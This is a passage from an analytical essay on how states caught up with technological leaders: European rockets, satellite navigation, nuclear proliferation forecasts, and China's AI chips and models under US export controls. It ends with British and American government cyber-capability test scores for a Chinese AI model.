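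Ariane first flew successfully on 24 December 1979, and Deschamps says the development stayed within its original budget. The CNES veterans naturally credit CNES's leadership, but the comparison with ELDO supports them. CNES hired much of the Europa III team, including its head, Yves Sillard, and took Ariane's first stage from the Europa III design. Many of the same people therefore succeeded under a different organisation. But they also had an easier rocket to build, so the change of organisation doesn't fully explain their success.

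American mistakes also helped Ariane. The US government had decided to launch its satellites on the Shuttle and let production of its older rockets run down. Then the Shuttle Challenger was destroyed in January 1986, and commercial customers needed another launcher. ESA's *The Ariane ‘success’ story* (2010) acknowledges this, but gives more weight to steady French policy and to the division of work between ESA and CNES, which designed the rockets, and Arianespace, which built and sold them. Within a few years Ariane had most of the world's commercial launches.

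Some of ELDO's problems returned after Europe's launchers succeeded. When ESA's members approved Ariane 5 in 1987, they all wanted a larger share of the work, according to European Sources Online's *The Europa syndrome*. In December 2002 an upgraded Ariane 5 failed because of a nozzle that a Swedish company had made for a German subcontractor of a French company. ESA took back control of the program from CNES the next year. An ESA official explained in Via Satellite's *ESA Regains Control Over Ariane 5 Program* (2003) that production was spread over too many contractors and too many people were responsible for it.

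Part of the cause is ESA's geographic return rule, under which the agency awards each country contracts roughly in proportion to what it pays in. The rule persuades governments to contribute, but it spreads the work across countries. European Spaceflight's *CNES Boss on Damage Control for ArianeGroup on Ariane 6 Failures* reports that Philippe Baptiste, then head of CNES, blamed the rule and complicated governance for Ariane 6's delays and missed price targets.

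### How reusable rockets reopened the race

ESA's members approved Ariane 6 in December 2014, intending it to cost about half as much per launch as Ariane 5. Like every large commercial rocket before it, Ariane 6 would fly only once. A year later, the American company SpaceX landed the first stage of a Falcon 9 after a launch to orbit, and in 2017 it reused one on another launch.

European planners had considered reusability and decided it wasn't worth the extra money and time, Space Daily reports. Their reasoning made some sense for Europe. If a first stage can fly ten times and Europe launches ten rockets a year, the factory builds only one first stage a year but still needs its buildings, tools and skilled staff, so much of the saving disappears. Alain Charmeau, who ran the company that makes Ariane, made this argument in 2018. SpaceX avoided the problem by launching thousands of its own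 Starlink internet satellites, which keep its rockets and factory busy.

The United States made 193 launches in 2025, China 93 and Europe seven, according to The Parliament Magazine's *The EU's space ambition has a rocket problem*. SpaceX advertises a Falcon 9 launch for around $70 million. In 2023, ESA's members agreed to subsidise Ariane 6 by up to €340 million a year so it could compete.

For a year, Europe had no reliable launcher of its own. Ariane 5 retired in July 2023, and its replacement, Ariane 6, did not fly until July 2024. The smaller Vega-C was grounded after a failure, and Russia had withdrawn the Soyuz rockets that Europe also used. The European Commission paid SpaceX €180 million to launch satellites for Galileo, the navigation system that Europe had built to be independent of the United States.

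Ariane matched the leaders, the first of the five outcomes, for about two decades. It is now in the second, independent but behind. Reaching orbit is no harder than before, and a government that only wants to launch its own spy satellites can still use an expensive rocket. But a company that wants foreign customers has to match SpaceX's price, and a government that wants thousands of satellites needs something like SpaceX's launch rate.

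### GPS and its rivals

The American Global Positioning System (GPS) was complete by 1995. Each satellite carries atomic clocks and broadcasts the time. A receiver calculates its distance from a satellite by multiplying the signal's delay by the speed of light. It needs signals from four satellites because it must find three coordinates and the error in its own clock.

A timing error of one microsecond changes a measured distance by 300 metres, so the US military could make GPS less accurate for everyone else by slightly disturbing the timing of the civilian signal. It did this until May 2000, leaving civilian users with errors of up to about 100 metres. It could also jam the civilian signal in a war zone while its own forces used an encrypted one.

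Five other powers built or rebuilt systems of their own. The costs below are rough, and they cover different periods and kinds of spending.

| System | Coverage | Dates | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLONASS (Soviet Union, then Russia) | Global | Complete in 1995, then decayed; restored in 2011 | $5 billion for the restoration |
| BeiDou (China) | Global | Regional service in 2012, global in 2020 | $10 billion |
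| Galileo (European Union) | Global | First services in December 2016 | €10 billion by 2020 |
| NavIC (India) | Regional | Seven satellites in orbit by 2016 | $330 million |
| QZSS (Japan) | Regional | Four-satellite service from 2018 | $1.7 billion |

A state can lose the ability to run its own navigation system, as Russia did in the 1990s. GLONASS satellites lasted only a few years, and when money ran out the network shrank to a handful. India has had similar trouble because atomic clocks on its NavIC satellites have failed. By July 2025 only four of the eleven it had launched could still be used for positioning, the minimum needed to calculate a position.

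Europe began with a cheaper option, EGNOS. Inside GNSS's *Inside Galileo* describes it as a system that corrects GPS signals and warns users when they are unreliable, but that is useless without GPS. In 1999 the European Commission proposed Galileo, a full navigation system under civilian control. Aviation Today (2002) reports that the United States lobbied against it and that President Jacques Chirac said the EU would become an "industrial and economic vassal" without it. EU ministers went ahead in March 2002 with a first phase priced at €3.2 billion. Private companies were meant to share the cost, but talks with them collapsed in 2007 and taxpayers paid for the whole constellation.

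Galileo is now at least as accurate as GPS for civilians, and BeiDou is close. Both reached the first outcome. The frontier in navigation moves slowly, which helped. Most users need a position to within a few metres, so a system that arrived twenty years after GPS was still useful.

### Did American assurances prevent duplication?

American officials knew early on that restricting launches might encourage competitors. Sebesta (1995), in *United States - European space cooperation in the post-Apollo programme*, quotes NASA's head, Thomas Paine, telling senators in 1970 that arbitrary limits on launches could stimulate independent European activity. That October the State Department offered to launch European satellites for any peaceful purpose if Europe took a substantial part in the Shuttle programme and Intelsat did not object.

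The offer shrank within months. Johnson set out the new terms in January 1971 in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, written to the head of Comsat, Intelsat's American member. Europe would have to persuade two-thirds of Intelsat's members before the United States was committed to launching a regional communications satellite. Johnson saw "only the remotest possibility" of such a vote if Washington was opposed. He also called it "obviously" preferable that Europe give up its own launcher.

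Washington then improved its terms. In a later letter, printed in *The Development of International Space Cooperation*, it dropped the requirement to join the Shuttle programme and expressed hope that Europe would now have "a basis for confidence". *Information Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for European Affairs (Stoessel)* reports that West German officials suggested in the autumn of 1972 that firmer assurances might convince other Europeans that they didn't need their own launcher. President Nixon restated the policy that October, with the Intelsat conditions still attached. Nine months later Europe approved Ariane. Venditti reports that, as late as 1974, a memorandum for Nixon suggested that more generous terms might still persuade Europe to cancel it.

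So nobody ever tested an unconditional assurance. The conditional ones had some effect, because Britain was content to rely on American rockets and West Germany nearly was. France wasn't content to do so and was willing to pay most of the cost of an alternative. Stoessel thought the French mainly wanted to be able to launch whatever they liked. An American promise could hardly guarantee that, since Washington could always change the promise, as it had in 1971.

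GPS is a better test because the United States kept its promise. In 1996 President Clinton promised to stop degrading the civilian signal within ten years, and he did so after four. Civilian accuracy immediately improved roughly tenfold. The EU still approved Galileo less than two years later, and it kept building the system after the United States announced in 2007 that its next generation of satellites would not be able to degrade the signal in that way.

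SpaceNews describes American officials as hoarse from explaining that a general shutdown of GPS was inconceivable, while the Commission kept warning of one in its brochures. The Commission had other reasons to pursue Galileo, including contracts for European industry, but its worry was not absurd. ESA's *Why Europe needs Galileo* cites a Commission estimate that 6–7% of Europe's economic output, about €800 billion, depended on satellite navigation. Even a very small chance of losing that output could justify a system costing €10 billion.

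Japan instead designed QZSS to supplement GPS, with satellites that pass high over Japanese cities where tall buildings block other signals. This suggests trust in a supplier can at least reduce duplication, though Japan has since decided to expand the system to seven satellites, enough to work without GPS. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) proposes negotiated guarantees of access to AI models, which would face the same problem of trust.

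When the United States could not stop Galileo, it negotiated over the system's signals. Europe had planned to put its encrypted signal on frequencies that overlapped with a new American military signal, so the United States could not have jammed Galileo's signal without harming its own. In June 2004 the two sides agreed that Europe would move its signal and that civilian receivers would be able to use Galileo and GPS together. China had joined Galileo as a paying partner in 2003, but was unhappy with its limited role and put its effort into BeiDou instead.

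## Nuclear weapons and the forecasts of their spread

Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and a few more than that have put a satellite into orbit on their own rocket. Both are fixed thresholds that many more countries could have reached. In 1966 one well-known analyst thought there might be 32 nuclear powers by 1995. Forecasters of that period were mostly right about which countries could build a bomb, but most of those countries never tried.

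### How many states tried and how many succeeded

Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, finds that 31 countries at least explored the idea of a nuclear weapons programme, 17 launched one, and ten acquired weapons they could deliver to a target. The ten are the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built a small arsenal in the 1980s and dismantled it in the 1990s (Wellerstein, *Proliferation, Nuclear*), so nine states have nuclear weapons today.

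Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, also counts 17 projects and divides them by starting date. Together the two counts give these base rates:

| Step | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Explored the idea, then launched a programme | 17 of 31 | 55% |
| Launched a programme, then acquired weapons | 10 of 17 | 59% |
| Explored the idea, then acquired weapons | 10 of 31 | 32% |
| Launched before 1970, then acquired weapons | 7 of 7 | 100% |
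| Launched since 1970, then acquired weapons | 3 of 10 | 30% |

The counts depend on what qualifies as a programme. Bleek gives his reasons for each classification and lists plausible alternatives. Hymans explains in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that he includes only projects with a clear commitment from the highest political level, which leaves out tentative studies and diplomatic bluffs. Jo and Gartzke, who compiled another dataset, date the start of a programme to the year the country's top decision-maker authorised it.

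Success also has more than one definition. Hymans generally counts a first big explosion as success, with exceptions for Israel and Pakistan, which are thought to have had working weapons without testing them. Bleek requires a deliverable weapon. India set off a nuclear explosion in 1974 but probably had no bomb that an aircraft could drop until the late 1980s. These choices change the dates of success more than the number of countries that succeeded.

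A success rate of 59% is high compared with the record in computers, where Japan matched the leaders but France, Britain, the Soviet bloc and Brazil did not. Countries seeking nuclear weapons had an easier goal, though, because they only had to build a bomb, not match the American arsenal, which no country since the Soviet Union has come close to doing.

The difference between the early and late projects is unlikely to be luck. If the ten successes had fallen at random among the 17 projects, all seven early ones would have succeeded only about once in 160 times. (Hymans may have chosen 1970 as the dividing line after looking at the data, which would make the pattern seem somewhat sharper than it is.)

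These rates also lump together states that could not build a bomb and states that changed their minds. The distinction matters for forecasting, because a state that gave up under pressure might well have succeeded if it had continued.

### Britain after the McMahon Act

Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in August 1943 to combine their countries' work on the atomic bomb, and a team of British scientists helped to build the first bombs at the American laboratory at Los Alamos. In 1944 the two leaders agreed to continue cooperating after the war. They kept these agreements secret, and most members of Congress did not know about them when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946. This law, usually called the McMahon Act, prohibited sharing nuclear weapons information with any other country, including Britain.

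A small group of British ministers decided in January 1947 to build a bomb anyway. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design, which resembled the American plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. New reactors at Windscale in north-west England produced the plutonium. Britain tested the bomb off the coast of Australia in October 1952, less than six years after the decision.

American denial therefore delayed Britain's bomb and made it more expensive, but didn't stop it. Britain was especially hard to stop because its scientists had already done much of the work once and remembered it. Hymans doubts that the law had much effect on other countries either, writing that it failed to stop nuclear knowledge from spreading at the time. Washington's later refusal to sell France computers for its hydrogen bomb also had little effect.

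Britain tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1957, and the next year Congress amended the law so that the two countries could exchange weapon designs again. By then the United States had less to gain from keeping secrets from Britain, and it wanted more help from its allies because the Soviet Union had just launched the first satellite.

Britain found it harder to keep its delivery systems up to date. Soviet air defences were improving, so Britain's bombers would soon need replacing. In 1960 the government cancelled its Blue Streak missile, which later became the first stage of the Europa rocket, and planned to buy an American missile called Skybolt. The United States cancelled Skybolt in 1962, and that December Kennedy agreed to sell Britain Polaris missiles for its submarines instead. British submarines now carry American Trident missiles with British-built warheads.

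Britain reached the fixed threshold on its own but returned to foreign technology for the part that kept changing. On the scale of five outcomes, its warheads reached the second, independent but behind, while its long-range missiles ended up in the fourth.

### Why Sweden and South Korea stopped

Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, classify potential nuclear states by the threat they faced, their power relative to their enemies, and the protection they had from allies. Sweden and South Korea both had a dangerous neighbour and explored building nuclear weapons, but only South Korea had a formal ally, the United States, whose protection it could lose.

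Sweden's defence research institute began studying nuclear weapons in 1945, and in 1954 the head of the armed forces publicly called for them. Sweden planned to use its own uranium in heavy-water reactors, which would supply both electricity and plutonium. The governing Social Democrats were divided. From the late 1950s they allowed only research into protection against nuclear attack, although scientists could learn a good deal about bomb design from it.

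By the mid-1960s Swedish officers had lost much of their enthusiasm for a nuclear bomb, because it would have taken money from the air force and other conventional forces. Many also expected that the United States would not let the Soviet Union conquer Sweden, even without a defense treaty. In August 1968 Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), promising not to acquire nuclear weapons.

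South Korea started later and stopped under more pressure. In 1971 the United States withdrew about 20,000 soldiers, one of its two divisions there, and President Park Chung-hee feared the rest would follow. He began a secret weapons programme and arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials discovered the programme after India's 1974 nuclear explosion led them to examine such purchases more closely. They threatened the alliance and the financing of a nuclear power station, and also lobbied France. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and gave up the French plant early the next year, though some of the work seems to have continued quietly.

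The power station made South Korea easier to threaten. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that civil nuclear programmes generally have this effect. They teach a country skills that are useful for building weapons, but they also make a secret weapons programme more likely to be discovered and give foreign suppliers something to withhold.

Both countries stopped for reasons other than engineering failure, so they are probably poor evidence about whether a determined industrial state could build a bomb.

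### The forecasts

*Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) reviewed six decades of forecasts by American intelligence agencies and independent experts. In the first important one, from 1948, American analysts thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb by mid-1953. They repeated that date in a report issued five days before the Soviet test of August 1949. In 1957 they expected China to need more than a decade to build a bomb, but it tested one in 1964.

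The forecasts overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons to most other countries. In 1957 American intelligence judged that Canada, France and Sweden could make weapons within ten years without outside help. By 1960 it estimated that Sweden was seven or eight years from a weapon and West Germany six to eight. The independent forecasts generally overestimated the spread even more.

| Forecast | Who might get the bomb | What happened |
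|---|---|---|
| National Planning Association, 1960 | 12 countries able to make a few bombs within five years | France and China had them by 1965, and India later |
| Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, 1963 | Eight new nuclear powers within a decade | China and Israel by 1973, then India and South Africa |
| Leonard Beaton, 1966 | Up to 32 nuclear states by 1995 | About eight in 1995 |
| CIA, 1975 | Ten more countries with the potential and the incentive | Pakistan and South Africa |

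The most famous warning came from President Kennedy in March 1963, a month after McNamara's memorandum. He told reporters that if the negotiations to ban nuclear tests failed, there could be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. The actual totals were six in 1970 and seven in 1975, if Israel and India both count. Yusuf describes the warning as a prediction of 15 to 25 new nuclear states by the 1970s, but Kennedy's figures were conditional and included the existing nuclear powers.

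McNamara's list was a better forecast than its reputation. Half of his eight countries eventually built a bomb, and he had distinguished those that badly wanted one, such as China, from those with little or unclear interest. Kennedy's public version left out that distinction.

Beaton had been much more cautious four years before he predicted 32. In 1962 he and John Maddox estimated when each of ten countries could build a bomb and separately described what each wanted. They estimated that Canada could have built one as early as 1957 but described its mood as hostile to having one. They gave 1969 for Sweden and noted that whether to have a bomb was still in dispute there. They expected the right incentives to keep countries like these from going ahead. Beaton changed his mind after China's test, and his second forecast was far less accurate than his first.

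According to Yusuf, every state that built a bomb had appeared on at least one forecaster's list beforehand. But if all the leading suspects had built one, there would have been at least 19 nuclear powers by 2009. Most forecasters also expected newcomers to lag far behind the superpowers in missiles and other delivery systems, and apart from China's progress they were largely correct. They therefore did well at predicting whether newcomers would keep up with a moving frontier, but badly at predicting which countries would cross the fixed threshold of building a bomb, where lack of ability wasn't what held most countries back.

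### Why they ran too high

Yusuf's main explanation is that forecasters treated the ability to build a bomb as an intention to build one. The National Planning Association, a private research group, worked from measures of technical and industrial strength. The British politician Denis Healey, later defence minister, wrote in 1960 that "no country has resisted the temptation" once it had the physical ability. Canada was already a counterexample, if Beaton and Maddox were right about when it became able to build a bomb.

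This mistake was still understandable in 1960, when four countries had tested bombs and forecasters could see their programmes much more easily than a country's decision not to have one. But forecasters were slow to change their minds as more countries abstained. Yusuf found no projection in which the continued spread of nuclear weapons was in doubt. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that American experts and policymakers shared a view of nuclear history that limited what they could imagine. Each new nuclear test also sharply raised the forecasts. In 1966 American intelligence thought only India was in a position to build a bomb in the next several years, but in 1975, the year after India's explosion, the CIA named ten more candidates.

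Alliances reduced demand for nuclear weapons. American intelligence recognized this in 1960, judging that European countries would probably resist building their own weapons as long as they trusted American protection. West Germany and Japan, which forecasters repeatedly named as potential nuclear powers, both had that protection. South Korea found that an ally could also punish a country for trying to build the weapons.

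The effect of the NPT, which came into force in 1970, is harder to judge. The treaty recognised five nuclear powers, and the other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to inspections of their civil nuclear work. In return they got access to civil nuclear technology and a promise that the five would pursue disarmament. Bunk, a history website, calls the early treaty "more signal than barrier". France and China did not join at first, and neither did Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan or South Africa, all of which had active programmes. Hymans adds that inspections and export controls remained weak until the 1990s.

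The treaty seems partly to have recorded what its members had already decided, since a country that wanted a bomb could refuse to sign. But a promise not to build one can change what a country wants if its neighbours make the same promise. Sweden had less reason to build a bomb once West Germany had agreed not to. The treaty also gave Washington a specific commitment to demand from South Korea. Few members have left. In an essay from around 2010, the American Academy of Arts & Sciences observed that an Iranian withdrawal would be only the second, after North Korea's.

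The forecasts may also have helped prevent the spread they predicted. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* calls the fear that reactors would spread the bomb a partly self-defeating prophecy, because worried governments acted to stop it from coming true. Kennedy used his own warning to argue for a test ban. There would probably have been more than ten nuclear powers if governments had ignored the forecasts, though nobody can tell how many.

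### Hymans and Kemp on how hard a bomb is

The successful projects that began before 1970 took about seven years on average, and the three that began later took about 17, even though nuclear knowledge had spread and industrial equipment had improved. Hymans thinks the later projects took longer because they were worse managed. In the early projects, even in Stalin's Soviet Union, scientists had considerable control over their own work. Most later projects took place in countries where rulers could and did overrule their experts on technical questions.

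His best example is Iraq. In 1987 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, asked the head of the centrifuge team how long it would take to get the first machine running. The team leader thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and promised one. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and an expensive rotor cracked on its first test. After ten years and about $1 billion, Iraq had produced no weapons-grade uranium. Libya did worse. It bought equipment for a whole enrichment plant from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, but much of it was still in packing crates when inspectors arrived after Libya gave up its program in 2003.

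Other accounts support Hymans on these two countries. A Carnegie Endowment review (2013) describes how Kamel abruptly switched enrichment methods and turned to black-market suppliers, which exposed the programme to foreign scrutiny. War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* argues that such dictators weaken state institutions to protect their own power and then can't run complicated technical projects.

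Hymans also answers the obvious alternative explanations fairly well. Lack of money can't explain the failures, since the states that failed had higher average incomes at the start than those that succeeded. Strict inspections under the treaty can't have started the slowdown, because they came about twenty years after it began. Foreign bombing seems at least as likely to speed a programme up as to slow it down, since Iraq committed itself to a weapons project only after Israel destroyed its reactor in 1981.

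Hymans's explanation is weaker as a general rule. He admits that the quality of a state's institutions is hard to measure, and it is easy to find bad management in a project that failed. China's bomb took only nine years under Mao, which Hymans credits to an exceptional manager, General Nie Rongzhen, who deferred to his scientists. North Korea is a bigger problem for his explanation, because few states better fit his description of personal rule. Hymans wrote in 2012 that neither of North Korea's two tests had worked properly, but in 2017 it tested a device many times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. South Korea, which scholars usually include among the 17 projects, gave up mainly because of its ally, regardless of how well the project was managed.

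Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, comes close to the opposite conclusion about difficulty. He studied the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier atoms drift outwards, leaving more of the useful kind near the centre. Each centrifuge separates them only a little, so a plant passes the gas through many in turn. The older method, which forced the gas through porous barriers, needed huge buildings and a huge amount of electricity. A centrifuge plant can be small, which makes it hard to find.

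Kemp concludes from the history of about twenty centrifuge programmes that nearly all states could now build basic centrifuges without foreign help. Fourteen countries did so with minimal technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Kemp points out that the technology needed for a bomb has stayed the same while countries' industrial abilities have grown. More countries should therefore be able to meet this fixed threshold over time. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

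Kemp's evidence is mostly about enriching uranium, and a state must also design and build a weapon. But enrichment is usually the hardest step for a state that doesn't use plutonium, so his argument covers most of the difficulty.

Kemp and Hymans disagree less than they seem to. Kemp accepts that a state must know how to run a research programme, and that weak institutions held back Libya and possibly Iraq. He expects such weakness to stop only a small number of future attempts, whereas Hymans expects it to stop or delay most of them. Both can be right about the past, because different kinds of countries were trying. Sweden, Italy and others learned to build centrifuges and went no further. Once most capable countries had stopped wanting a bomb, the states still trying were often those least able to manage a large project, so the success rate could fall even as the task became easier.

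The 30% rate since 1970 is therefore a poor guide to the chances of a country like Japan. A rich, well-run state that really wanted a bomb and could withstand foreign pressure would very probably succeed. No such state has made a determined attempt since the 1970s, so the record contains no direct test of this.

Iran's case is also inconclusive. Hymans suggested in 2012 that Iran might take a very long time to build a bomb or fail, and it still had none when Israel and the United States attacked its enrichment plants in June 2025. But by then it had enriched uranium to 60%, most of the way to weapons grade, and American intelligence agencies believed that its leaders had not decided to build a weapon. Sabotage and a 2015 agreement limiting its nuclear programme had also slowed it down.

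### What carries over to AI

Some AI capabilities resemble the bomb because they have a fixed threshold. If a model needs a certain level of skill to carry out a dangerous cyberattack, the number of countries able to train such a model should grow as chips and methods improve. How many do so will depend partly on alliances, pressure and what their governments want. Counting only the countries with enough engineers and electricity would repeat the mistake forecasters made in 1960.

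The 59% success rate shouldn't be applied to frontier AI developers, though. They have to keep up with the leaders, which makes them more like Britain's missile builders than its bomb designers.

Politics may also limit the number of frontier AI developers less than it limited the number of nuclear states, because AI models have more commercial uses than nuclear weapons. Sweden lost no export industry when it ended its weapons program, and it kept its nuclear power stations. If the government had lost interest, no company would have built bombs to sell to the public. An AI model that could help with a cyberattack can also write software and answer customers' questions, so a country that chose not to develop one would lose income. Companies might also develop one without waiting for a national decision.

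A country also has less need for its own AI developer if it can rent a foreign model. No country sold access to its nuclear arsenal. The nearest equivalent was an ally's promise of protection, which West Germany and Japan accepted instead of building their own bombs.

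## China's chips and AI models under US export controls

China is the only country besides the United States whose companies train models near the frontier. Chinese companies trail the American leaders by months, but they have trained mostly on American chips. Huawei makes the main Chinese alternative. Its chips are about four years behind Nvidia's, and a shortage of advanced memory limits how many it can produce.

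### The supercomputer ban of 2015

In February 2015 the US Commerce Department put four Chinese supercomputing centres on a list of organisations that need a licence to buy American technology, saying their machines supported nuclear weapons research. This stopped Intel from selling processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, then the fastest computer in the world. In June 2016 China unveiled a computer nearly three times as fast, the Sunway TaihuLight, with about 41,000 Chinese-designed processors.

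The ban can't have caused China to build the TaihuLight supercomputer, though people often cite it as an example of export controls backfiring. Sixteen months is too short to design a processor and build a supercomputer around it, and an earlier Chinese machine had used chips from the same family in 2011. The ban may have brought the project more money and attention.

The TaihuLight also had slow memory. On a benchmark that requires moving a lot of data, it reached about 0.3% of its theoretical speed, and the older Tianhe-2 beat it. Memory is still the weak point of Chinese AI hardware.

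### The controls since 2019 and China's response

The United States restricted sales to Huawei in 2019 and in 2020 cut the company off from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of the most advanced chips. In October 2022 it extended the controls to all of China, covering powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that Washington tightened the rules in October 2023 and in April 2025 required licences even for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. Washington lifted that requirement in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

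In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), total shipments to China may not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users, and the exporter must identify the users and prevent others from renting the chips remotely. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies had to wait several months to order any H200s, and could then order them only for certain institutions and uses. Beijing wants its AI companies to have good chips but also to buy from Chinese chipmakers.

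China had been subsidising its chipmakers since well before 2022. Its national chip investment fund dates from 2014, and a third round in May 2024 raised 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion.

### Huawei's chips and SMIC's factories

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million chips for Nvidia. The newest Ascend chip, the 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Huawei's 2026 output would be equal to about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to about 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power.

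The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes most of the newer Ascend chips, fitting about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC fits twice as many on Nvidia's latest chips. SMIC doesn't have the ASML machines that print the finest circuits, so it has to use older machines and expose the same layer several times, which is slower and ruins more chips.

If manufacturing defects are spread evenly, the share of chips that work falls exponentially with their area. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect density, only 0.7^(800/137), or about 12%, of chips measuring 800 square millimetres would work. This is probably why Huawei shrank the two main pieces of silicon in its Ascend chips from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400.

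China is trying to build its own advanced lithography machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had a prototype that could generate the right kind of light but had not yet made working chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect such machines to be useful before 2030. Meanwhile, China still buys heavily from foreign toolmakers, and in 2024 it spent about $38 billion on products and services from the main ones.

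Huawei also plans to stack two layers of circuits so that a chip holds more transistors without finer printing. It is trying this on phone chips first, and the first stacked Ascend is due in 2030. Nvidia expects to stack much denser layers in 2028. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The Soviet bloc's mainframes also lagged IBM's by a constant interval, which was about twice as long.

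### The memory shortage

The main bottleneck in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. It consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor, so that data can reach it very quickly. Without it, an AI chip spends much of its time waiting for data. Epoch AI estimates which memory Huawei's chips will use this year:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
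| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

On these figures, only 16% of the chips have Chinese HBM, and about a third rely on foreign HBM. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in late 2024, just before a US ban took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. The 16% figure may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source.

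Processors are less scarce. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculates that SMIC could make millions of Ascend processors a month with at most 20,000 silicon wafers, and conservatively estimates SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 at 60,000 wafers a month.

The HBM shortage should ease as CXMT, China's largest memory maker, expands, but this won't be enough for Huawei to catch up. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 and get 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for about 200 times as much computing power in total. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in memory to shrink to about 11 times by 2028, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte to grow to about 9 times because its chips are improving faster than Huawei's. Nvidia would then have about 100 times as much computing power in total.

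On optimistic assumptions about memory, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That is more than half of what Nvidia is making in 2026, so China could probably train models of today's scale on its own chips by 2030. Huawei's 2030 output would still be only 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### Share of the Chinese market

Chinese chipmakers have done much better in their home market than these comparisons suggest. Nvidia had about 90% of that market before the controls, according to Epoch AI. By 2025 its share had fallen below 60%, and Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips, Tom's Hardware reports.

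Estimates of Chinese suppliers' share of the country's AI chip market in 2026 vary widely. The research firm TrendForce projected that they would get about half of the market for high-end AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Tom's Hardware also reports that Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue and that Nvidia's chief executive puts his company's share at zero. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA and AMD Could Fall to 10% of China AI Chip Market* cites a forecast that domestic chips will take around 90% of the market.

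Whichever figure is right, Huawei and its rivals have a large share of a market in which Chinese buyers want many more chips than they can get. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10% of the AI computing power sold worldwide since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, compared with 72% in the United States. Huawei's own data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Ascend chips, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one.

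### How many developers, and how far behind

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts at least seven leading Chinese developers in *Red Lines* (2026): Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had noted in November 2025 that more Chinese companies were reaching the level of China's best models. China therefore doesn't depend on one national champion in AI the way France did in computers.

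Estimates of the lag depend on what the tests measure. CAISI's estimate of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro covers several kinds of task. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested only cyber skills and found a smaller gap for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which was about four months behind on narrow tasks and up to seven on long ones (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*).

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios reports that it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a comparison of front-end coding (building the parts of websites that users see). Only those two models did better in an overall ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

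### The British and American tests of Kimi K3

A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI published a much less flattering result. They tested Kimi K3 on the simulated attack on a corporate network and on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The average ExploitBench score for the American models comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

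| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 flaws | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed in the 32-step network attack | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Full network attacks completed | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best |

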